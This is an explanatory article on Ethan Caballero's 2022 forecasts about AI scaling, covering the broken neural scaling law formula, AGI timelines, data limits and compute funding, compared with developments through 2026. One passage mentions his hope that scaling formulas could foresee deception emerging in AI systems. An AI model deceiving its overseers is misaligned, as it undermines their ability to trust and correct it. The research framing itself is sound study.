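# Ethan Caballero's 2022 forecasts about AI scaling, and how they have fared

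## What did Caballero say in 2022, and how literally should it be taken?

Ethan Caballero is a machine-learning researcher who became known in 2022 for his views on the future of artificial intelligence. He was then a student at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and two of the field's main conferences had published his work on how neural networks perform on data unlike their training data. That year he gave two interviews on Michaël Trazzi's podcast about AI progress and its risks. He argued that most progress in AI comes from scale, meaning increases in computing power, data and model size. He also argued that a mathematical formula can predict what larger systems will do, and that alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people want) is a matter of finding and fixing whatever gets worse with scale.

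The first interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, came out in early May 2022. A few weeks earlier, three much-discussed systems had appeared almost together: DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, Google's larger language model PaLM, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The conversation is loose and gossipy, covering scaling laws, supercomputer funding, start-ups and alignment. The second interview followed in early November 2022, shortly after Caballero and three co-authors posted a paper on their formula, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), which joins several simpler scaling laws into one curve. The paper, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

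### Scaling laws, upstream and downstream

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to build it. These are usually compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), the amount of training data, and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). Researchers count text data in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

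Most of the scaling laws in use in 2022 were power laws. In a power law, each multiplication of the input changes the output by a fixed factor. With L for the model's error and C for training compute, the relation is

L = A × C^(−α)

where researchers estimate the constants A and α from a series of small models. On a graph with two logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line; A sets its height and α its slope. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put α for compute at about 0.05. At that slope a tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error takes roughly a million times as much compute. The gains are expensive, but a laboratory can see them coming. It can train small models, draw the line, and read off the error of a model that it cannot yet afford.

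That error measures upstream performance, which is how well a model does on its own training objective. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the objective was predicting the next word. Downstream performance is how well a model does on tasks people care about, such as arithmetic or answering questions, and researchers usually report it as accuracy on a benchmark. Caballero told The Inside View that nobody cares much about upstream performance for its own sake. It was just the first thing researchers learned to predict.

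Nearly all his claims depend on this distinction. A forecaster can predict next year's next-word error to two decimal places and still not know whether the model will be able to add four-digit numbers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, had argued that specific abilities are hard to foresee even where the overall error falls smoothly. Caballero said in the first interview that he did not believe this. Half a year later, he tried to show in the BNSL paper that downstream performance also follows a curve that can be extrapolated.

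### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The first interview took place while researchers were changing their minds about how to use training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data.

Kaplan's team estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, so most extra compute should go into a larger model and the dataset should grow only slowly. Caballero put the rule in round numbers, saying that if compute grows a billionfold, the model should grow a millionfold and the dataset a thousandfold. On this account, compute was the bottleneck, and data would become one only much later, when the scaling curves for compute and data cross.

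In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Caballero remembered this one-to-one ratio but said more than once that he had forgotten how fast the model should grow with compute. By the product rule above, if both factors grow equally, each grows as the square root of compute, so a billionfold increase in compute requires about 32,000 times the parameters and 32,000 times the data. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

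Caballero concluded that developers of text and code models would run short of data sooner than they had expected. He expected hardware to remain the limit for video models, because YouTube held more video than anyone had the compute to use.

The episode also bears on how far to trust Caballero's kind of argument. Kaplan's lines were straight over many orders of magnitude, but the advice people took from them lasted about two years. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large a correction the network makes at each training step, because Kaplan's team had not matched it to the length of each training run. Flaws in small experiments carry over into any extrapolation from them, and a close fit does not reveal those flaws.

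### "Scale is all you need"

The slogan began on a shirt made by Jordi Armengol-Estapé, a former Mila intern whom Caballero had apparently won over to scaling. Its message was that scale is all you need and that AGI is coming. Caballero uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. He posted a picture of the shirt, and his supervisor Irina Rish began selling copies of the shirt to raise money for scaling research. Trazzi later used the slogan in a series of interviews at Mila, inviting people to change his mind.

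At a talk in 2017, Caballero heard about an early paper on predictable scaling from the Chinese company Baidu. He stayed neutral on the idea until about the middle of 2019, when Aran Komatsuzaki, a doctoral student who later helped build the open language model GPT-J, persuaded him that scaling would take over the field. In the episode notes of *The Inside View*, Trazzi (2024) lists a later conversation in which Komatsuzaki gives his side of the story.

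Read literally, the slogan overstates what Caballero believed. In the first interview, he imagined training a model with 10^15 parameters on all of YouTube, then having hundreds of such models compete in an open-ended simulation to learn the abilities they hadn't learned from video, which involves much more than making one network bigger. His main argument was about how researchers should choose between methods.

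Suppose that method A has an error of 0.5 × C^(−0.1) and method B an error of C^(−0.2), where C is the amount of compute in some unit. A university group with 100 units measures an error of 0.32 for A and 0.40 for B, and publishes A. The two methods have equal error at about 1,000 units. At a million units, A's error is 0.13 and B's is 0.06, so a group with that much compute would choose B.

Caballero thought much academic work was in the same position as that university group. He complained that researchers publish papers at prestigious conferences proposing built-in assumptions about the data that help on a tiny budget, but never check whether those assumptions would still help someone training a trillion-parameter model on YouTube. He suggested estimating the compute and data budgets people will have in five years and working on methods that will still be worth using then. He applied this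 test when Trazzi asked how a model might learn from video. One approach was to predict every pixel, and the other was contrastive learning, which places frames that are close in time close together in the model's internal representation. Caballero expected contrastive learning to win because researchers at Facebook seemed to think it had better downstream scaling.

Caballero's general point is sound arithmetic, since a steeper line eventually overtakes a shallower one. How often real methods cross in this way is an empirical question, and he gave no count in the interview. The slides by Caballero and colleagues say that the best methods at small scale "often are not" the best at large scale, which is about as strong a claim as he could safely make. Some improvements lower the whole line without changing its slope. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes recent algorithmic progress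 as being of this kind. A year of refinements cuts the compute needed for a given quality to about a third, but does not change the rate at which compute needs grow as quality improves. Such an improvement is useful at any budget, so it is worth finding even for a small laboratory. A group can tell which kind of improvement it has only by measuring its method at several scales, a step Caballero accused academics of skipping.

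Caballero also worked on an academic budget, and Trazzi asked how he could do scaling experiments. The standard reply is that scaling laws predict the outcome of a large run from small ones, so the large run is unnecessary. Caballero conceded that this had mostly been true for upstream performance, while everyone wanted to know about downstream performance. Without a formula for downstream tasks, his advice to look five years ahead was hard for anyone to follow.

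Caballero also argued that companies and armies have such strong incentives to reach AGI by the quickest route that they will take it, whatever anyone would prefer. People who worry about safety should therefore identify that route early and reduce the "alignment tax" on it, the extra burden of making a system safe. The 2023 slides repeat the argument and describe the fastest path to *beneficial* AGI as whatever scales best on all the downstream measures that matter, including alignment. The argument's weak point is its premise that the quickest route is inevitable, which fails if governments or companies can agree to slow down or rule out certain designs. Caballero offered little against that possibility beyond observing that the leaders in such a race would be too powerful for others to stop.

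Trazzi pressed him on whether his own research would speed up the race. Caballero answered that safety work needs the same formula, because a fix that works on a small model may fail at a trillion parameters, and only a reliable extrapolation would show this in advance. When Trazzi replied that Kaplan or someone else would find the formula anyway, Caballero said he did not know.

Other guests disputed the larger claim. After the first interview, Trazzi spoke to Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and Mila, who agreed that scale is necessary but rejected the idea of AGI as incoherent. The next guest, the philosopher Raphaël Millière, was a critic of what he called "scaling maximalism". He discussed at length how systems generalise beyond their training data and combine familiar concepts into new ones. Someone could fully accept their objection to the slogan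 and still think that Caballero was right about testing methods at several scales.

### Jokes, hearsay and forecasts

Caballero's manner makes him easy to misquote. Around the time of the second interview, he announced on Twitter a one-billion-dollar prize for anyone who could "break" the BNSL formula. He said the money would come from the family office of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who had died in 2017. When Trazzi published written highlights of the interview, one commenter took the prize as a sign that Caballero was a crackpot. A former moderator of the chat server of EleutherAI, a grassroots AI research group, gave a more serious warning that Caballero had a long habit of making misleading and sometimes false statements about scaling on the server, and that the moderators had at times deleted his posts or suspended him.

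His two supervisors answered in the same thread. Rish wrote that the paper was entirely serious and that she enjoyed his provocative humour; she had herself promised to double the prize. David Krueger called the work legitimate and Caballero's communication style unusual. Both co-authored the paper they were vouching for, so they were hardly neutral, and Krueger mentioned that he had not listened to the interview. Their replies are a reason to take the formula seriously, but they do not rebut the moderator's complaint about Caballero's casual remarks.

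Apart from the jokes, Caballero's 2022 statements fall into four groups: dated forecasts, conditional claims, technical claims and hearsay. Dated forecasts are the simplest to grade, because they can be judged once the date arrives or is close enough. The best known is his median of 2040 for AGI, which is later than his reputation for short timelines suggests.

A conditional claim is untested if its condition has failed, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong. Caballero said, for example, that whoever has the best way of paying for supercomputers will be first to AGI, provided every competitor is willing to put its money into the largest training run it can afford. He also said that most organisations are not willing.

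His technical claims can be checked without waiting for a particular date. Anyone can fit the BNSL formula to the results of small models and compare its predictions with the results of larger models left out of the fit. His claim that alignment problems are things that worsen with scale can be checked similarly wherever someone has a measurement to plot.

Caballero's loosely worded claims can still be graded if he gave a figure when asked. For example, he said that three new language-model start-ups had each raised "a zillion dollars". When Trazzi asked what that meant, he said more than $60 million.

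Hearsay that Caballero repeated counts neither for nor against him, because its accuracy reflects on whoever started it. He told The Inside View that Google had language models far larger than GPT-3 that it left out of its papers. When Trazzi asked for the source, he said only that he had heard things from people. He suggested that OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper soon after training ended, but when asked, he admitted that he did not know. He also said that Rish had already sold more than ten of the scaling shirts to Anthropic. According to an erratum in the transcript, the shirts were a gift and had not been sent at the time of the recording.

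## What is a broken neural scaling law, and does it predict what larger models will do?

On logarithmic axes, a broken neural scaling law (BNSL) looks like a chain of nearly straight segments, each of them a power law, with a bend, or break, between each pair. Astrophysicists already used curves of this shape, which is where Caballero and colleagues got the idea. The formula is

y = a + (b·x^(−c0)) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

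Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute, parameters or training examples, and y is the measure of performance, such as an error rate. The symbol ∏ means that the formula multiplies together one factor for each break. Researchers estimate the constants from models they have already trained:

- a is the level that y approaches as x grows without limit.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c0 is the slope of the first segment.
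- d_i is the value of x at which break number i occurs.
- c_i is the change in slope at that break. A positive value makes the error fall faster, and a sufficiently negative one makes it rise.
- f_i sets how gradual the break is. A small value gives a sharp corner and a large value a long, smooth bend.

A broken neural scaling law with no breaks is an ordinary power law plus a constant. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and one with two has nine.

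The example curve has a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0.1 and a single break at d1 = 1,000, where the slope steepens by c1 = 0.4. A tenfold increase in x cuts the error by about 21 percent well below the break and by about 68 percent well above it. The table compares a sharp and a smooth version of this break with the prediction from extending the first power law.

| x | First power law extended | Sharp break (f1 = 0.1) | Smooth break (f1 = 1) |
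|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.380 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.158 | 0.153 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Both versions reach an error of about 0.05 at x = 100,000, where the first power law predicts 0.32. But at x = 100, the sharp break has changed the error by less than one part in a hundred billion, which no experiment could detect. The smooth break has already lowered it from 0.631 to 0.607, so someone with precise measurements could see the curve bending and estimate where it was heading. This is why only smooth breaks can be foreseen. Even then, chance variation between training runs can hide the 4 percent difference unless the researcher averages many runs at each size.

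### The tests in the paper

The authors concede that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so evidence for it has to come from extrapolation, not from a close fit to existing results.

For their main comparison, they used scaling results that Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released in 2022. They tested BNSL against four older formulas: a plain power law, a power law plus a constant, and two more flexible variants. In 72 vision tasks, image classifiers had to learn new categories from 5, 10 or 25 examples each. BNSL extrapolated best on 50 of these tasks (69.44 percent), and the runner-up was best on 10. BNSL was also best on 15 of 20 language tasks (75 percent). Half of those 20 were upstream measures, which older formulas already handled fairly well. On the ten downstream tasks, BNSL was best on seven.

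BNSL was the best of the five formulas overall, but its errors varied a lot and were sometimes large. For one classifier tested on ImageNet, a standard image collection, BNSL's predictions were off by roughly 0.7 percent, compared with about 13 percent for the plain power law. For another classifier on a smaller collection, Caltech101, BNSL was off by more than 20 percent and the plain power law again by about 13 percent. BNSL's extra constants let its curve fit real bends in the data, but they also let it fit noise.

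The authors also took published GPT-3 results for eight model sizes, fitted the curve to seven, and predicted the results of the largest model, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. The predictions they show are good. But they explain that they chose tasks on which results vary little from run to run, and that for many other tasks seven points are far too few. A laboratory planning a large language model will often have too few points as well, since it can't afford to train each size many times. In all these tests, the results at larger scale already existed when the authors fitted their curves.

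BNSL has a clearer advantage where performance gets worse for a while and then improves again, a pattern called double descent. None of the four older formulas can produce such a curve, whatever their constants. The paper shows BNSL extrapolating two examples of double descent from machine translation.

The most extreme case was four-digit addition. The authors trained a small network on 144 to 1,008 example sums, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. The curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, after which performance improved much faster. BNSL extrapolated the later part accurately, but only when the fit included results from at least 720 examples, well past the break.

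To find out how much of this was due to noise, they used the fitted formula to generate artificial data without noise. The fit still needed points up to 415. With perfect measurements, they could therefore have stopped collecting data at about the break, but they could not have detected it from far below. Each run in the real experiment took less than two hours on one graphics processor, which made a thousand repetitions possible.

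### Can the formula say when the next break comes?

In 2022, a commenter on Trazzi's written highlights of the second interview objected that the formula works for any stretch of scaling already measured but cannot predict when the next break will occur. Caballero replied that it can if the next break is smooth enough, though this requires a very large number of training runs. He agreed that it cannot if the break is sharp.

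"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" acknowledges that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest model in the fit. The same limit applies to Caballero's hope of using the formula to foresee deception in AI systems.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier dismissal of Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which he read as claiming that capabilities cannot be predicted. If an ability arrives through a sharp break, his own paper supports most of Anthropic's actual argument. His paper does rebut the stronger claim he attributed to Anthropic, because it shows that some downstream curves are regular enough to extrapolate once the bend has begun. How many important abilities arrive through sharp breaks remains in dispute, and his paper doesn't count them.

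The paper's definition of emergence makes such a count harder. Abilities are commonly called "emergent" when they seem to appear suddenly, but *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* defines emergence as any scaling behaviour with at least one break. By that definition every plot in the paper shows emergence, including those with gentle, unsurprising bends, so success on "emergent" tasks is less impressive than it sounds.

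### Later tests of downstream prediction

BNSL has since become a standard of comparison. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, compared it with their own method, which predicts a range of likely outcomes instead of a single curve. They generated artificial scaling curves, some with up to three breaks, hid the right-hand part of each, and trained a network to predict the hidden part. On real scaling data, their method predicted better than the existing formulas, especially when there were few points to fit.

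They also faulted BNSL for predicting that performance will worsen forever if the last few measurements are getting worse, although in most known cases it eventually improves again. A flat stretch in the measurements is ambiguous, because the model may have reached its limit or may be about to improve sharply.

Lee and colleagues, who were trying to improve on BNSL, trained their network on artificial curves. When a curve had several segments, they hid only points within the last one, so the network never had to predict a new break. They considered that task inherently too difficult, since almost anything could happen. They therefore did not address the question the commenter had raised three years earlier.

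In a broader check, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project to see whether performance followed a simple curve when plotted against pretraining loss, the model's error after its first and largest stage of training. It did for 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

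This was a test of simpler formulas, and part of the result favours Caballero. A BNSL can describe jumps and changes of direction that a simple curve cannot, and Lourie and colleagues cite his paper on this point, though no formula helps much when the points are scattered with no trend.

The team also found that a single task may not have a single scaling law. They compared ten tasks that two research groups had both studied. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, performance changed direction with scale in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. A bend in a curve may therefore come from how researchers set up a test, and a formula fitted in one laboratory may fail in another. The team acknowledges that better measurement methods could remove some of this inconsistency.

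The situation had not changed much by August 2026. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that attempts to find downstream scaling laws have had mixed results, and that it is more dependable to predict pretraining loss first and then translate it into task performance. The translation holds across changes in model size, architecture and the way text is split into tokens, if the training data stays the same.

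Laboratories appear to prefer this indirect route. Lourie and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 team among those who predict a loss for a task and then convert it into a score. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 scaling laws were Caballero's starting point, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. There is no public sign that a leading laboratory uses BNSL to plan its models, though companies keep most of their planning methods private.

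The indirect route can also fail, because later stages of training can change what a model does without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, so even a perfect forecast of o3's loss would not have predicted the improvement. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

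*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, found a large drift among reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast over time (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) as they did for the best open models overall. Ivanov cautions that this figure may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

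### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, a kind of upstream record that outsiders had seldom seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. The figures are log-perplexities, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values are better.

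*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain worked on the data with Tom Cunningham at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two straight lines meeting in February 2026 fitted the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and at a rate of about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token had been rising by about 2 percent a year, then rose at a rate of about 17 percent a year.

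The bend looks like a break in a BNSL, but the horizontal axis shows dates. A BNSL describes how performance changes as one quantity, such as compute, increases while the method stays the same. OpenAI's methods changed over these years, and its published plot does not show how much compute each model used. Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better methods.

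Moves of the second kind can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the same compute budget, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Caballero had run into the problem himself. He told The Inside View that recent progress in mathematics had surprised him, because the researcher Dan Hendrycks had extrapolated benchmark results and found that mathematics scaled worse than other subjects.

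The cause of OpenAI's acceleration is still disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute almost at once. That would fit the long flat stretch before the bend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also mentions worries that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, or the small test sample, may have distorted the graph, but he doubts that its shape is an artefact.

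Two broader capability indices stayed on trend while loss did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

A forecast of upstream loss itself would have had a large error. Someone who extended OpenAI's earlier trend in February 2026 would have expected log-perplexity to fall by about 0.017 over the next nine months, but at the rate METR measured, it fell by about 0.12.

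## How have his forecasts about AGI, data, money and companies fared?

Caballero's AGI forecast consists of a few short answers in the first interview. He told The Inside View that his median was 2040 and his 10 percent date was probably about 2035. Trazzi also asked for a 90 percent date, but Caballero never gave one. Later in the conversation he said, "It may be 10 years, but not five years." Ten years from then is spring 2032, and his own figures put the chance of AGI by that date below 10 percent. The statements are barely consistent, and the later one on its own makes his timelines seem shorter than they were.

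In the transcript, he credits his definition of AGI to the "NASA website". This looks like a transcription error, because the wording is almost exactly that of OpenAI's charter.

The five years run out in spring 2027, and that part of the forecast will probably hold. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Such effects would lag behind the technology, but a system that outperformed people at most paid work would be hard to overlook.

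### 2040 beside other forecasts

A forecast of 2040 was not radical in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on AI timelines came up in the interview, moved her own median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 that August. In the report, she had multiplied the computation a dollar buys by the dollars people would be willing to spend. Caballero objected that the chips training a single huge model must exchange data very quickly, so the limit is the fastest single supercomputer, not the total computing power the world can afford. That limit has since loosened, and Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres.

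Forecasters today disagree far more widely than Caballero and Cotra did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

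Multiplying those figures gives the experts roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, compared with Caballero's 50 percent by 2040. Multiplying group medians is crude, but the gap is large. The survey's definition was stricter than Caballero's in requiring AI to surpass humans in every office occupation, rather than just at most valuable tasks, but looser in leaving out physical work, since he included robotics.

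The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the other end. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers with no AI. That is narrower than Caballero's AGI. Their other milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is closer to it, and they give it a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028. On that view, his forecast was more than a decade too late.

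I would not simply split the difference, and neither should a reader: the errors of recent years have mostly run one way.

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. These underestimates make the 2040 forecast look more likely to be too late than too early, though an 18-month record is weak evidence about the next 14 years.

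### Video, robots and coding models

Caballero expected a long wait for AGI because he thought video scaled much worse than text. He agreed with Trazzi that a system that could talk perfectly but could not do robotic work would not be AGI. He thought a model would have to learn about the physical world from something like YouTube, and that hardware would not improve enough in five years to get far enough along the scaling curve for video.

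He gave no figure for "worse", but presumably he meant that useful abilities arrive only at much larger budgets. He can't have meant that video models must grow faster as budgets rise, because OpenAI researchers had found that the best model size grows with compute at the same rate for text, images and video, and he called this a big unexplained result.

People who build video models partly agree with him. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers of OpenAI's video generator say that video holds less intelligence per bit than text, but that there is far more of it and they do not expect to run out soon. However, Ethan He, who led xAI's video generator Grok Imagine, argues in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next* that video models get their intelligence mainly from language models, not from training on video. If so, video models depend on language models, which is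 the reverse of the dependence Caballero expected. Robotics has followed a similar pattern. Google DeepMind built its 2023 robot model RT-2 by taking a model already trained on text and images from the web and teaching it to output movements as if they were words.

His argument still holds up best on physical work. Both 2026 forecasts above concern office work, so either could come true while robots lag behind.

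Trazzi replied in 2022 that good coding models would make engineers so productive that everything else would speed up. Caballero thought this could happen within ten years, but not five, if engineers used the models to design better hardware. The speed-up has come sooner, and through software. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic put its own share above 80 percent in June (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). By September, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

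The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up software development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, the delay was in code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

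A better test of Trazzi's argument is whether the models themselves improve faster. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central figure. Lifland and colleagues name this assessment as the largest single reason for their new dates, so those dates are subject to the same uncertainty.

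METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That fits poorly with a slogan about scale and favours Trazzi's side of the exchange.

AI improved even faster at mathematics, which Caballero had expected to scale badly. Many researchers had also expected slow progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class. He adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in that same month.

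### How much text is there?

Caballero's estimate of the available text came from a conversation with Jared Kaplan. By this estimate, the most capable organisation might obtain 500 billion tokens on a pessimistic view and 10 trillion on an optimistic one, mostly in English. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

Trazzi asked how large a model this would allow, and Caballero had not worked it out under the new Chinchilla rule. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 500 billion tokens suit a model of 25 billion parameters, a seventh the size of GPT-3, and 10 trillion suit one of 500 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needs

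6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the optimistic figure had been a real limit, laboratories following the Chinchilla rule would have been close to it within a year of the interview.

Developers have since trained models on more than Caballero's upper figure of about 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, including some text written by other models. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, thirty times Caballero's upper figure, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Its estimate was higher partly because it counted all languages and allowed for repeated use of the same text.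 Epoch also projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, so Caballero may yet be right that text will become scarce, although he was wrong about how soon.

He also underrated one way around a data shortage. Trazzi proposed that a coding company could get free training data by tracking which suggestions its users accepted. Caballero saw human feedback mainly as a tool for alignment, and said that nobody knew how to improve pretraining with it. Developers have since made large gains with reinforcement learning after pretraining. This method suits code especially well because developers can test automatically whether a program works.

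The second interview covered the use of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, to produce training text for GPT-4. A month earlier, the newsletter Import AI (2022) had already pointed out that developers could use Whisper to greatly enlarge their text datasets, and had connected this with Chinchilla's need for large amounts of data. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper and used the text to train GPT-4.

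A million hours of speech is a modest amount of text, though. At 150 words a minute, it comes to 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens, which is 4 percent of what GPT-3 was trained on. If the transcripts mattered, it was probably because they captured conversation and explanation that people rarely write down.

### Who pays for the supercomputers?

Caballero said, "Whoever has the best funding model for supercomputers wins." Nobody has won yet, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public models at the end of 2026, can all pay for enormous training runs. Money alone has not been enough. Meta spent about $70 billion on capital projects in 2025, most of it on computing, but none of its models is among the strongest.

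Caballero had heard from Kaplan that Google and Amazon owned at least ten times as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic but divided it among many teams. Google changed course in 2023, when it merged its two main AI laboratories.

He expected fear to increase spending on AI. In his scenario, the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed institute, spends $40 billion training a model with 10^15 parameters on all of YouTube. Kaplan then takes his straight-line scaling plots to the White House and argues that America must do the same. The academy was a reasonable candidate in 2022 because it had announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters the year before. There is no public evidence that it attempted anything like that training run.

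The $40 billion budget would also have been too small to train a model with 10^15 parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, training such a model takes 2 × 10^16 tokens and about 10^32 operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, $40 billion buys about 3 × 10^28 operations, too few by a factor of about 4,000. A model that used only a few of its parameters at a time would need less computation, but it would have to use an extremely small fraction of them to fit the budget.

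Something like the press conference did take place in January 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of Oracle and SoftBank. Stargate was a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The alarm over China came days later, for the opposite reason to the one Caballero had imagined. DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, had produced a strong model cheaply.

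Caballero also repeated a story that OpenAI planned to train a model with 100 trillion parameters by 2024. He said it came from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, around the time of Microsoft's 2019 investment, and added that Chinchilla might have changed the plan. The story probably began with a Financial Times interview that year, in which Brockman talked about spending Microsoft's billion dollars within five years, or by 2024, on a system that could run a "human brain-sized" model. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. In 2021 a chip-company executive told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, and the number spread. Altman dismissed the rumour in January 2023. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but the most widely repeated outside estimate is under 2 trillion.

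### The three start-ups

Caballero's worst judgment about companies was that OpenAI was "a small actor" now that former Google researchers had founded Adept, Character.AI and Inflection. He said their founders had more clout in some ways than OpenAI had had.

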